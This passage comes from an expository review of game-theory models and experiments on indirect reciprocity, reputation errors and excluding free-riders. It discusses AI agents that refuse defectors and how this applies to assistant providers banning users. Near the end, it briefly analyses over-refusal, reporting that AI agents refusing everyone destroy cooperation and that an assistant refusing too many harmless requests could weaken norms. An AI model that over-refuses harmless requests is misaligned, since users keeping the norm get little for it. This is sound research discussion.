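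Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck had already tested such a link in an experiment published in 2002. They put 114 first-year students into 19 groups of six and gave each student 20 German marks (DM). In the public goods game, each student could pay DM 2.50 into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided among all six. Contributors got back only DM 0.83 of their own payment, losing DM 1.67. In the helping game, a donor could pay DM 2.50 to give another student DM 4. The students played under pseudonyms, and a public screen showed each potential recipient's record in both games.

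Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds, and their contributions to the pool stayed high. The other nine groups played eight rounds of the public goods game first, and their contributions fell. Cooperation recovered immediately when they moved on to the helping game. In the alternating groups, students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next round. Those who were refused lost DM 4 in help, more than the DM 1.67 they had saved by not contributing, and the students who refused them also saved money.

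All groups then played four more rounds of the public goods game. The experimenters told about half the groups that the helping game would not return. Contributions fell in those groups and held up in the others, where students could still expect to need help. This is good evidence of deterrence, because nobody could refuse anyone help during those rounds. But the students could not leave their group or get help elsewhere, and the record they saw was complete and accurate.

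In a 2009 model by Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, donors could help, refuse, or punish by giving up some of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's. Punishing was more efficient than refusing only under a narrow range of conditions. Adding punishment often lowered the average payoff. Where reputations were very unreliable or punishers had to give up a lot, a population that punished could end up worse off than one in which everybody always defected.

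*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) still gives punishment a productive role, alongside defection as a means of protection. For an assistant, the 2009 result suggests that refusing to serve offenders may work better than fining or harming them, provided that they lose something when refused.

### When observers disagree

Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners rely on everyone agreeing about who is in bad standing. In the model, the whole group knows when a member fails to help by accident. Panchanathan and Boyd did not analyse errors of perception, which lead people to disagree about who helped, because the mathematics became intractable.

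*Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* distinguishes between a donor failing to give the help they intended and an observer mistaking what the donor did. If all observers share one opinion of each person, either error gives the donor the wrong reputation, but observers still agree about it. Under private assessment, where each observer keeps their own opinion of everyone, observation errors make them disagree.

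Suppose Dan refused to help Eva. Ann saw this, but Cara mistakenly thinks he helped Eva. Ann now refuses Dan. Cara believes Dan is good, so she concludes that Ann has refused a good person, and she refuses Ann. Ben thinks well of Ann, so he now considers Cara bad and refuses her. All three follow the same rule, and none of them has refused anyone they thought was good, but Ann and Cara have both lost help because of one mistake about Dan.

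Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, points out that justified refusal solves the problem with image scoring but may create a new one when others misread the refuser's intent. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, call this by its established name, the punishment dilemma. A company that bans a user without publishing its reasons puts outsiders in Cara's position, since they may learn of the ban but not the offence.

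A simplified version of Pires and Santos' equations shows how fast disagreement can grow. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, observers use stern judging, nobody fails to help by accident, and 1% of assessments are wrong. Each person considers a share r of the others good, and their opinions are independent of one another. A donor and an observer then disagree about the recipient with probability D = 2r(1 − r). If they agree, the observer approves of whatever the donor does. If they disagree, the observer condemns it. Allowing for the 1% of errors, the share of good opinions after the next round of judgements is

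0.99 − 0.98D.

If everyone starts out good, 1% of opinions are bad after one round, 13% after four, 36% after six and half after eight, and the share stays there. Discriminators, defectors and unconditional cooperators are then all considered good half of the time, so reputations no longer contain any information about conduct. With b = 3 and c = 1, a lone defector in this population gets an average payoff of 1.5, while a discriminator gets 1.

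The same calculation for the other rules gives the share of people whom a typical observer eventually considers good, which is also the share of interactions in which discriminators help:

| | Everyone shares one opinion | Each observer has their own |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 99% | 91% |
| Stern judging | 99% | 50% |
| Shunning | 50% | 1% |

Image scoring already does poorly under public assessment, and private assessment makes it no worse, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation and so have nothing to disagree about. Simple standing does best because disagreement about the recipient matters only when someone refuses to help. An observer who sees Ann help somebody they consider bad does not hold it against her.

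Simple standing is also vulnerable when opinions are private. When everyone shares one opinion, a discriminator averages 1.98 and a lone unconditional cooperator 1.97, so discriminating does slightly better than helping everyone. With private opinions, the discriminator's average falls to 1.82 and the unconditional cooperator's stays at 1.97. Discriminators no longer have the advantage that kept Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners ahead, because refusing now loses them more through damaged reputations than they gain by not helping. Defectors average 0.30 and cannot invade directly, but they can return once unconditional cooperators have replaced enough of the discriminators.

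In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues examined all of the leading eight under private, noisy and incomplete information. Most were no longer stable once observers made errors of perception. Even when one evolved, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common. *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness* (2025) reports that the strict rules (stern judging and a related rule called Judging) fail to sustain cooperation when disagreement arises. This seriously limits the earlier results, since rules that look almost equally good with a shared record can perform very differently without one.

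### Ways to restore agreement

Gossip is the obvious remedy, because people who compare opinions before they judge are less likely to condemn a justified refusal. They do not have to agree about everyone. Suppose that under stern judging, gossip leads the donor and the observer to the same opinion of the recipient in half of all cases, and they judge independently in the rest. The share of good opinions then settles at 91% instead of 50%. A discriminator averages 1.82, an unconditional cooperator 1.70 and a defector 0.30, so discriminators again do best. This assumes that the gossip is honest, since someone who spreads false stories could make people agree on the wrong opinion.

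Observers can also gather more evidence before they condemn anyone. Michel-Mata and colleagues proposed in 2024 that observers judge a donor on more than one action. If they watch two independent interactions and call the donor bad only when both look bad, then with the same 1% error rate and stern judging, over 99.9% of opinions about discriminators are good, while defectors pass as good only about 2% of the time. The population can recover even if half of all opinions start out bad. A provider that bans people after several separate violations instead of one does something similar, although its evidence may be less independent if the same faulty classifier flagged every violation.

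*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* applies a similar principle but replaces the two labels with scores. If people help everyone above a certain score, one misjudged action lowers a person's score by a point or so, which rarely puts someone with a long good record below the threshold. But a person with a very high score can commit several offences before anyone refuses to help them.

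A second look mostly helps the innocent, but tolerance without more evidence also helps the guilty, so it is less promising. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes between generous judgements and generous acts, such as occasionally helping someone bad. If observers under stern judging randomly turn one in ten bad verdicts into good ones, discriminators are considered good 56% of the time and defectors 50%, but defectors still earn more, at 1.50 against 1.11. If observers pardon four in ten, discriminators earn 1.64 and defectors 1.53, but unconditional cooperators earn slightly more than either, at 1.67.

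A public institution could judge reputations on everyone's behalf. Many models assume that reputations are public, and *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) mentions that a central judge could make them so by observing interactions and broadcasting reputations. This can help a lot under stern judging, where cooperation rises from 50% to 99% when opinions are shared rather than private, as in the comparison above. Pires and Santos propose an AI agent as another way to get people to agree on reputations.

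Somebody has to pay for an institution that rates people, and some may be tempted to use its ratings without contributing, which creates another free-rider problem. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* suggests giving a bad reputation to those who do not pay, before any helping begins, so that discriminators, who help only people with good reputations, refuse them too. The prospect of being refused then gives people a reason to pay for the ratings. This works only if the people who do not pay need help from those who use the ratings.

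## Exclusion from a group's shared benefits

Under indirect reciprocity, a refusal hurts a wrongdoer only if enough other people know about the offence and refuse too. Models of social exclusion can work without reputations, because a single member can exclude a wrongdoer from everything the group produces, knowing only what that person has just done. Similarly, a provider can close an account based on its own records.

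### The public goods game

Most models of exclusion use the public goods game. Milinski's students played a version of it. Each member of a group can pay into a common pot. The pot is then multiplied by a fixed factor, and all members share it equally, including those who paid nothing.

Suppose five players can each contribute 1 to a pot that is tripled and split equally among them. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 5 to 15 and each player receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If one player free-rides, the pot grows from 4 to 12 and each player receives 2.4. The free-rider nets the full 2.4, while each contributor nets 1.4. Compared with full contribution, the free-rider gains 0.4 and each of the others loses 0.6. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

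A player who contributes 1 gets back a fifth of 3, or 0.6, and so loses 0.4 whatever the others do. With n players, a contribution of c and a multiplier of r, the loss is c(1 − r/n). Players face a dilemma when r is between 1 and n, because each contribution then benefits the group as a whole but leaves the contributor worse off.

### Why exclusion can spread

*The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2012) compares three types of player. Cooperators contribute and defectors do not. Excluders contribute and also pay a cost, γ, to shut out each defector in their group. An excluded defector earns nothing, and the remaining members split the pot.

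Suppose one of the four contributors in the example is an excluder and γ is 0.03. The free-rider gets 0 instead of 2.4. The other four share the 12, so each receives 3. The three cooperators end up with 2 and the excluder with 1.97. All four do better than the 1.4 they would have had with the free-rider in the group.

In the model, groups form at random from a very large population, and people copy those who earn more. Let x, y and z be the population shares of cooperators, defectors and excluders. In the five-player example, the average payoffs are:

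- Excluder: 2 − 4γy
- Cooperator: 2 − 2.4y(1 − z)³
- Defector: 2.4x(1 − z)³

The powers of 1 − z are there because defectors take a share only in groups that contain no excluder.

A single excluder in a population of defectors contributes 1, shuts out the other four members of its group and keeps the whole pot of 3. After subtracting its contribution and the cost of exclusion, it earns 1.88. Defectors everywhere earn 0, so people start to copy the excluder. Exclusion can spread this way for any γ below 0.5, or in general below (r − 1)c/(n − 1). The limit is lower in larger groups because a lone excluder has more defectors to remove.

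A lone player who fines defectors instead of excluding them does badly. Suppose a punisher pays 0.03 to fine each defector 0.5. In a group with four defectors, the punisher loses 0.4 by contributing and 0.12 by fining, for a total of −0.52. Each defector still gains 0.1, receiving 0.6 from the punisher's contribution and paying a fine of 0.5. Nearly all other defectors never meet a punisher and earn 0, so nobody has a reason to copy the punisher. With these numbers, punishers can displace defectors only if they already make up about a quarter of the population.

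Cooperators who leave the excluding to others are second-order free riders, like those in Panchanathan and Boyd's model. In any one group they earn slightly more than the excluders. But cooperators sometimes end up in a group with defectors and no excluder, which never happens to an excluder. With γ at 0.03, excluders therefore earn more on average than cooperators until excluders make up about 63% of the population. If a few defectors keep appearing, the share of excluders settles near that level. Punishers have no such advantage, and every wave of defectors reduces their numbers relative to cooperators. Once punishers fall below 20% of the population, defectors can take over.

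In this model, very few excluders are needed to deter defection. A lone defector among contributors gets 2.4 if none of the other four members is an excluder and 0 if any of them is, while contributing brings 2. Defecting therefore gains 0.4 when no excluder is present and loses 2 when one is, so it is worse on average once the chance of meeting an excluder exceeds one in six. That happens when excluders make up more than about 4.5% of the population.

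In *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, Liu, Chen and Szolnoki likewise found that exclusion always outperformed the corresponding form of punishment, whether or not people could opt out of the game.

The lone excluder's success depends on the assumption that one person's contribution triples even when nobody else contributes, which makes contributing profitable as soon as the defectors are gone. Many real projects would not meet this assumption. The other members also gain directly from each exclusion, whereas an assistant's other users do not get a larger share of anything when it refuses to help with a smear campaign. The closest parallel is removing the subscribers who ran Claude's coding assistant continuously in the background, which would leave more computing capacity for everyone else.

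### When exclusion fails or monitoring costs money

Exclusion can fail. If each attempt to exclude a defector succeeds only half the time, Sasaki and Uchida's payoff formula gives a lone excluder among four defectors an average of 1.16 from the pot of 3, barely more than its contribution of 1. The highest cost of exclusion at which excluders can spread when rare then falls from 0.5 to about 0.04.

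Failures matter much less once excluders are common, because several of them try to remove the same person. If each attempt fails half the time, a defector who faces four excluders escapes all of them only one time in 16. In Sasaki and Uchida's simulations with this failure rate, excluders could not spread when rare at costs of 0.13 and 0.18, but once established, they sustained cooperation. At a cost of 0.28, cooperation collapsed. A provider that checks each user with one classifier does not get four separate attempts, and a user who has found a way past the classifier may get past it every time.

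Excluders also have to remove most of the defectors in their group. If a lone excluder can remove only one of four defectors, the pot of 3 is split four ways and the excluder receives 0.75, which is less than it contributed. With γ at 0.03, the excluder must remove at least three of the four to make a net gain.

Sasaki and Uchida assume that noticing a defector costs little or nothing. If excluders must pay for monitoring even when there are no defectors, they always do worse than cooperators once the defectors are gone. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (2018) derives the same result for a fixed monitoring cost. Excluders then decline until defectors can return. A provider can spread the cost of monitoring over all its customers, so it avoids this problem as long as they do not leave for a cheaper service that monitors less.

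Defectors may also adapt. Sasaki and Uchida expect exclusion to favour players who can tell when they are at risk of exclusion and cooperate only then. Excluders would have to devote more resources to catching them, which could lead to an arms race.

### Timing, selection and neighbours

Sasaki and Uchida's groups play only one round. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) studies groups that play ten rounds on average. Monitoring reduces an excluder's payoff by 0.1 once, and each defector they remove reduces it by another 0.4. Removed defectors lose their share of the benefits from that round and all later ones.

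With five players and a multiplier of 3, excluders can spread among defectors if they exclude them by the eighth of ten rounds, but not if they wait until the ninth. A lone excluder loses 0.4 in each round before the exclusion and gains 2 in each round from then on. If the exclusion comes in round eight, the excluder loses 2.8 over the first seven rounds and gains 6 over the last three. Subtracting 1.7 for monitoring and exclusion leaves a net gain of 1.5. If the exclusion comes in round nine, the excluder has a net loss of 0.9.

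Even with early exclusion, the population in this model cycles, because excluders bear a monitoring cost that cooperators avoid. Cooperators displace excluders, defectors exploit the cooperators, and excluders then displace the defectors. Cooperators are still the most common type on average over the cycle. If exclusion comes too late, defectors take over permanently.

When excluders remove an offender late, the offender has already collected most of the available benefits. OpenAI's ban on the user in the Takaichi case had a similar weakness, because the campaign had already run.

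A group can also keep defectors out by choosing whom to invite. In Liu and Chen's *Indirect exclusion can promote cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022), a randomly chosen member organises the rounds after the first and tries to invite those who contributed. Exclusion carries no fee. The organiser recognises a contributor with probability p and mistakenly admits a defector with probability 1 − p.

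Cooperators took over when p was 0.8 and the game lasted six rounds, and they coexisted with defectors when p was 0.6 and it lasted five. They died out when the game lasted only two rounds and p was 0.01, meaning the organiser nearly always picked the wrong people. In longer games, improving recognition by raising p from a low level at first reduced the share of cooperators, which grew only when p rose further. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences also admit people selectively, but based on their work rather than their contributions to a common pot.

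Exclusion can survive at much higher costs when people always deal with the same neighbours. In Szolnoki and Chen's *Alliance formation with exclusion in the spatial public goods game* (2017), each player sits on a square grid and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Excluders in a cluster pay only at its border with defectors, because those in the middle have nobody to exclude. With a multiplier of 3.8, excluders on their own could drive out defectors as long as excluding four of them cost less than about 6.7. The limit rose to about 9.4 when there were also cooperators who didn't exclude anyone, although such second-order free riders undermine punishers in other models. This higher limit is more than three times the 2.8 that each member of a fully cooperative group earns from one game.

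With a multiplier of 2, neither excluders nor punishers could survive against defectors with only cooperators to help them. When excluders and punishers were both present, they formed clusters that slowly grew until no defectors were left. Users of an assistant have no such fixed neighbours, so these results apply better to workplaces or villages than to customers of a large online service.

Free-riders might also exclude contributors, for instance to get rid of rivals. *Antisocial peer exclusion does not eliminate the effectiveness of prosocial peer exclusion* (2024) examines this in another spatial version of the game and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

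### Experiments in which groups could expel members

In experiments, people exclude free-riders, and the threat of exclusion changes behaviour. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) reports an experiment with 128 students in groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, every student received 10 experimental dollars, and each dollar put in a shared pot paid 0.20 to every member of the group. When the students could not expel anyone, contributions fell from 67% of their money in the first period to 8% in the last.

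In the other version, students could vote to expel each other after every period except the last. Expulsion required votes from at least half of the group, and each student who had voted for a successful expulsion paid about one US cent. Among students who had already played without expulsion, contributions rose to nearly 98% by period 12. Students who began with the expulsion version contributed 87% in the first period and between 90% and 94% in most later ones. When they played it a second time, every remaining member contributed everything in periods 10 to 13.

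The threat of expulsion raised contributions more than the expulsions themselves did. On average, groups expelled fewer than three of their 16 members, always the lowest contributors or those just above them. Contributions were higher from the first period, before anyone could have been expelled, and students who received some votes for expulsion but stayed in the group then contributed more. The warnings in Anthropic's new usage policy might work in the same way. In the experiment, however, contributions collapsed in the last period, when students could no longer vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that relying on the threat kept the students from learning to trust one another.

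Expelled students moved to a second group for the rest of the game. They received 5 dollars per period there instead of 10, and the group was always too small for contributing to be profitable, so most of them soon stopped contributing. They ended up with about 5 dollars per period, while a member of a full group in which everyone contributed earned 32.

*Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, 2005) tested exclusion in smaller groups, where losing a member hurts the others more. In Bonn, 96 students in groups of six played ten periods with exclusion and ten without. Each student received 10 tokens per period, and each token put in the pot paid 0.6 to every member. Three votes were enough to exclude someone from a full group for the rest of the ten periods.

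The groups excluded 33 of the 96 students, nearly half of those 33 in the first two periods. Contributions among the remaining students rose above 80%, and were still around 70% with the excluded students counted as contributing nothing. Average earnings rose even though the groups were smaller. In the published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), contributions were significantly higher in every period except the first and last. The students in Bonn may therefore have had to see exclusion used before it changed their behavior, unlike those in the other experiment.

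Excluded students kept their 10 tokens per period but received nothing from the pot, so they earned as much as they would have in a group where nobody contributed. A member of a full group in which everyone contributed earned 36. The financial penalty was harsher in Cinyabuguma's experiment, where expelled students earned only half what they would have in a group where nobody contributed. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues still saw their own form of exclusion as harsher than Cinyabuguma's, which let expelled students go on playing with others.

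Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied 216 participants who played in groups of four and changed groups after every round, never meeting the same person twice within a game. Each participant received 10 points per round and played three games of six rounds. In the basic game, they saw only what their current group did. In the gossip game, they could also send a note about one member to that person's next group. In the third game, the next group could read such notes and vote to exclude one person for a round.

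Participants contributed an average of 17.5 out of a possible 60 points in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip and 42.9 with gossip and exclusion. Contributions fell from round to round in the first two games and rose in the third. Gossip alone accounted for nearly half of the total increase. No game had exclusion without gossip, so the experiment did not measure the effect of exclusion by itself. Exclusion reduced earnings at first, because a group of three had a smaller pot and a lower multiplier, but by the last round the game with exclusion produced the highest earnings.

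Participants excluded by their group earned nothing for one round and could then play again. When they returned, they contributed 2.9 points more than before, compared with an increase of 0.3 points among the rest. Participants kept moving to new groups, as a banned user might, but each new group could learn from the notes what they had done.

In *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, Solda and Villeval (2018) found that people cooperated more after a long exclusion than after a short one when the experimenters set the length, but not when the group voted on it. In groups that voted, a quick return limited retaliation. A provider's ban is closer to an exclusion whose length is set from outside, because users do not vote on it.

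### What the excluded could still earn

The table compares what a player gained by free-riding once with what they then lost, assuming a full group in which everyone else contributed everything.

| | Gain from free-riding once | Earnings per round as a contributor | Earnings per round when excluded | Length of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinyabuguma and colleagues | 8 dollars | 32 dollars | About 5 dollars | Rest of the game |
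| Maier-Rigaud and colleagues | 4 tokens | 36 tokens | 10 tokens | Rest of the game |
| Feinberg and colleagues | 5 points | 20 points | 0 points | One round |

In all three experiments, players excluded for a single round lost more than three times what they had gained by free-riding. None of the experiments varied what excluded players could earn, so they do not show how much milder exclusion could be and still deter free-riding. The models assume exclusion at least as severe as in the experiments. In Sasaki and Uchida's model, excluded defectors get nothing from the group, and in the model by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, they get nothing in any later round.

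Only Cinyabuguma's expelled students had another group to go to, and the experimenters had deliberately made it a poor one. A banned user, by contrast, may find an equally good assistant at a rival company.

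## Adding an AI agent that helps only those who cooperate

In the models so far, the people who refuse wrongdoers can stop doing so. Discriminators are replaced by unconditional cooperators, and excluders who give up some of their payoff to monitor others are replaced by members who leave the monitoring to someone else. An AI agent with a fixed strategy does not copy whoever gets a higher payoff, so it keeps refusing defectors even when hardly any are left. In several recent models, researchers add such agents to a population of people and calculate how many are needed to sustain cooperation.

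### The basic threshold

Booker and colleagues let people and AI agents meet at random and play the version of the donation game in which both players can help. People either cooperate or defect, and tend to copy those who earn more. The AI agents never change their strategy. A refusing AI, which Booker and colleagues call "Discriminatory AI", helps people who cooperate and refuses those who defect, and it always identifies both correctly.

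Let α be the refusing share, the fraction of a person's interactions that are with such an AI, and let x be the share of people who cooperate. In a very large population, a cooperator always pays c and receives b from the AI and from other cooperators. A defector pays nothing and receives b only from human cooperators. Their average payoffs are:

- Cooperator: b(α + (1 − α)x) − c
- Defector: b(1 − α)x

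The difference is αb − c, so cooperators earn more if

α > c/b.

Booker and colleagues give the difference for any prisoner's dilemma, and their formula reduces to this one in the donation game. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators earn more than defectors only if more than a third of people's interactions are with the refusing AI. A defector earns 0.4 more than a cooperator when the share is a fifth, and the cooperator earns 0.5 more when it is a half.

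The condition has the same form as Nowak's q > c/b, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Both α and q measure how often a defector meets someone who refuses to help them because they defected.

The share of cooperators, x, cancels out of the difference. Each cooperator therefore gains as much from the AI when cooperators are rare as when they are common, so cooperation can spread from a very small number. It also lasts, because the AI agents remain after the defectors have gone.

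Chance matters more in small populations. According to Booker and colleagues' formula, 100 people who mix with 60 refusing AI agents (α of about 38%) cooperate about 75% of the time when the intensity of selection, β, is 0.1, and almost all of the time when β is 1. The AI gives cooperators the same small advantage in both cases, but people pay little attention to that advantage when β is 0.1.

A third is a large share for an assistant. If it accounts for 5% of the occasions when someone depends on help, that help has to be worth more than 20 times what the person saves by breaking the norm. The AI in the model also withholds all help from the defector in that encounter, which is closer to an account ban than to a declined request.

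### Why an AI that helps everyone sometimes does better

Booker and colleagues compared the refusing AI with a "Samaritan AI" that helps everyone. The Samaritan AI led to more cooperation when β was low, and the refusing AI led to more when β was high. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) is a journal version of this work.

A Samaritan AI, which helps everyone, benefits defectors as much as cooperators, so defectors keep their advantage of c. It raises cooperation only because people in the model copy AI agents as well as each other. A defector who compares themselves with a Samaritan AI starts cooperating with probability 1/(1 + e^(βc)). With c = 1, that is nearly one half at β = 0.1 and almost zero at β = 10. Because this AI never defects, copying it can only add cooperators. The refusing AI treats people as they treat it,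 so copying it doesn't change their behavior.

In a very large population, Booker and colleagues' general condition implies that everyone ends up cooperating if Samaritan agents make up more than 1 − e^(−βc) of the population. The shorter formula they print for this case appears to contain an algebraic error. The table compares the two thresholds for b = 3 and c = 1.

| Intensity of selection (β) | Share of refusing AI needed | Share of Samaritan AI needed |
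|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 63% |
| 10 | 33% | Over 99.9% |

Below its threshold, the Samaritan AI still sustains some cooperation. At β = 1 and a share of 20%, about 15% of people cooperate, while none would with the same share of refusing AI.

All of this depends on people treating the AI as a role model. An assistant has no earnings that users could compare with their own, and being helped by ChatGPT may not make someone more helpful to others. If people do not copy the AI at all, the Samaritan AI has no effect in this model, but the threshold for the refusing AI stays the same because that AI works by changing what people earn. A little experimental evidence also counts against relying on kindness alone. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which people cooperated with fair AI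 agents about as much as with other people, but not as much with selfish or consistently cooperative agents.

### People with fixed neighbours

Fewer AI agents may be enough when people always deal with the same neighbours. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed bots at random on a network in which everyone has k neighbours. The bots help neighbours who cooperate and refuse those who defect. People copy only other people, and selection is very weak. Cooperation becomes more common than defection if the bots' share of the network exceeds

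((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 11% for four neighbours, 26% for ten and 33% for a hundred. It is lower in sparse networks because cooperators form clusters and help one another. As the number of neighbours grows, this advantage disappears and the threshold approaches c/b, as in Booker and colleagues' model. An assistant with millions of users is much closer to the case with many neighbours. The two thresholds also correspond to different outcomes, since Fu and colleagues require only that people cooperate more than half of the time.

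Bots that do nothing also help in this model, because they separate cooperators from some of the defectors who would exploit them. With four neighbours, these bots would have to make up a third of the network instead of 11%.

Fu and colleagues also found that cooperation fell when there were too many bots. In simulations with four neighbours per player and a benefit 3.5 times the cost, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40 to 50% of the network. Beyond that, the bots still rewarded cooperation, but people surrounded by bots had few other people to copy, so successful behaviour could not spread. With the highest shares of bots, people cooperated about half of the time, as they would by chance.

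### When people can refuse defectors too

People in Booker and colleagues' model can only cooperate or defect, so only the AI can refuse help selectively. In the 2024 model by Pires and Santos, people can also become discriminators. Everyone has a public reputation, good or bad, assigned under one of the four assessment rules. The population has 100 members, some of them AI agents that always follow the discriminator strategy. Three kinds of error each occur 1% of the time: a donor does the opposite of what they intend, an observer assigns the wrong label, or a donor misremembers the recipient's label.

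Without AI agents, people hardly cooperated unless the benefit was at least about 2.5 times the cost. Pires and Santos then set b = 2 and c = 1 and added discriminating AI agents:

| Assessment rule | Effect of discriminating AI agents at b = 2, c = 1 |
|---|---|
| Simple standing | A small share is enough for high cooperation |
| Stern judging | A small share is enough for high cooperation |
| Image scoring | Cooperation rises at first, then falls slightly as their share grows |
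| Shunning | Little effect |

For simple standing and stern judging, a share of about 5% was enough. With the benefit lowered to 1.1, it took about 15%. (The paper prints these shares as 0.05% and 0.15%, but one agent in a population of 100 is already 1%.) In Booker and colleagues' model, the refusing share would have to exceed 50% for a benefit of 2 and 91% for a benefit of 1.1.

Some arithmetic helps explain the gap. In a population of defectors and discriminators under simple standing or stern judging, with no errors, discriminators always have a good reputation. A defector has a good reputation if the last person they refused had a bad one, and otherwise has a bad reputation. If a share g of the population has a good reputation, a defector therefore has one with probability 1 − g.

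Let d be the share of discriminators, human and AI together. A discriminator receives b from other discriminators and pays c whenever the recipient is good, for an average of bd − cg. A defector averages bd(1 − g). The discriminator earns more if bd > c, or

d > c/b.

This is the same threshold as before, but now people count towards it. With a benefit of 2, half of the population must be discriminators, and AI agents can be a small part of that half. They mainly help the discriminator strategy get started, because they never abandon it when it does badly and people who copy them become discriminators too. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying the AI agents, the agents had a weaker effect but the pattern was the same, so imitation explains only part of the effect. The rest comes from what people gain and lose in their encounters with the AI.

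When AI agents helped everyone, total cooperation rose only because the agents cooperated. People exploited them and cooperated about as much as before. Even a small share of AI agents that refused everyone destroyed cooperation under every assessment rule, including when the benefit was high. An assistant that refuses too many harmless requests could have a similar but smaller effect, since users who keep the norm would get little for it.

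Pires and Santos also tested what happens when people have a fixed opinion of AI. If everyone always considered the AI agents good, cooperation rose sharply under all four rules. It rose even under shunning, because people could now earn a good reputation by helping the AI agents. If everyone always considered the AI agents bad, a few agents still increased cooperation under every rule except shunning, but larger numbers reduced it. Discriminating agents with a bad reputation refuse each other, and people lose opportunities to earn a good reputation.

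Cooperation held up under simple standing and stern judging until wrong labels became common, then dropped sharply. An error rate of only 1% had a noticeable effect under image scoring and shunning.

### Private opinions and a single AI

People often disagree about who deserves help, so it is generous to assume that reputations are public. In Pires and Santos's 2025 model, each of 100 people has a private opinion of every other person. With probability α, a person's next interaction is with the AI, and otherwise it is with another person. The AI can be a single agent or many that share every opinion. People cannot copy the AI, so it can affect them only through what they earn and how they judge one another.

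In this model, when a person refuses to help someone, observers consider whether the recipient deserved it, but they consider any refusal by the AI bad. Pires and Santos base this difference on research in which people judged machines by their actions and humans by their intentions.

Without the AI, people cooperated very little under three of the four rules, even when the benefit was several times the cost. How much the refusing AI changed this depended on the rule. The last column of the table gives the refusing share at which a lone unconditional cooperator among defectors earns more than they do, for b = 3 and c = 1. It comes from a version of Pires and Santos' equations that assumes no errors occur.

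| Assessment rule | Cooperation without the AI | Cooperation with the refusing AI | Share needed by a lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Moderate at best (below 65%) | Rises steadily | 33% |
| Simple standing | Close to zero | High even at a low share | 50% |
| Shunning | Close to zero | Jumps to almost universal at a higher share | 58% |
| Stern judging | Close to zero | Jumps to almost universal at a higher share | 67% |

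The shares in the last column differ because the AI has to identify the cooperators. This is easy under image scoring, where everyone who helps is good, so the threshold is c/b as before. Under shunning, a cooperator who helps a defector gets a bad reputation. The AI rates itself as good, so it rates a cooperator as good only if that person's last encounter was with the AI, which has probability α. It therefore helps the cooperator in a share α of their encounters with it, and those encounters are a share α of the total. The cooperator gains α²b, which exceeds c when α is above 58%. Identifying cooperators is harder still under stern judging, because defectors can earn a good reputation by refusing each other.

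Once nearly everyone cooperates, the AI rarely misjudges anyone, and a share of just over a third is enough under all four rules. Establishing a norm is therefore harder than maintaining one under shunning and stern judging, as it was for Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners.

Simple standing does better in the full model than the 50% suggests, because people refuse defectors too. The AI gives defectors a bad reputation that people come to share, so human discriminators can refuse them. Cooperation rose under all three norms, although the AI made people agree more under simple standing and stern judging and less under shunning. Without the AI, agreement under shunning benefits nobody, because people who follow that rule mostly agree that everyone is bad.

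The simpler standard for judging the AI also matters, because the AI generally did more good when people judged it leniently. When Pires and Santos had people judge it by the same rule as everyone else, cooperation increased under simple standing, which forgives justified refusals. Under shunning, which does not forgive them and also condemns helping a bad person, the benefit had to be higher for the AI to have the same effect. Under stern judging, cooperation also rose sharply at a lower benefit, but people still disagreed about each other and their opinions stayed uninformative.

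### How an AI that helps everyone can weaken a norm

In the private-opinion model, adding an AI that helped everyone lowered cooperation under image scoring and simple standing. Under the other two rules, people mostly didn't cooperate, whether or not the AI was present. These results are worse than those of the 2024 model, where such agents made little difference to people's behaviour.

This is probably because the AI makes people less dependent on each other. Suppose everyone else is a discriminator and recognises defectors. Without the AI, a defector loses the full benefit of 3 and saves 1. If 70% of their interactions are with an AI that helps everyone, they lose only 30% of the benefit, or 0.9, which is less than the 1 they save, so they are better off defecting. An assistant that serves everybody may therefore not be neutral, because people who get from it what they used to get from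 colleagues or neighbours have less to lose from a bad reputation among them.

An AI that refuses defectors also makes people less inclined to refuse them. With b = 3, c = 1 and simple standing, the population moved from all defectors to a majority of unconditional cooperators and a minority of discriminators. People no longer needed to refuse defectors themselves, because the AI did, and they avoided the risk that others would misread a justified refusal. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the AI.

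Such a population cooperates, but it has lost most of its own defences against defectors. If the AI disappeared, or its provider stopped enforcing the norm, defectors would be among people who help everyone. Defectors thrived in the same conditions in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, and the students in Cinyabuguma's experiment stopped contributing once they could no longer expel anyone.

### Rejecting unfair offers

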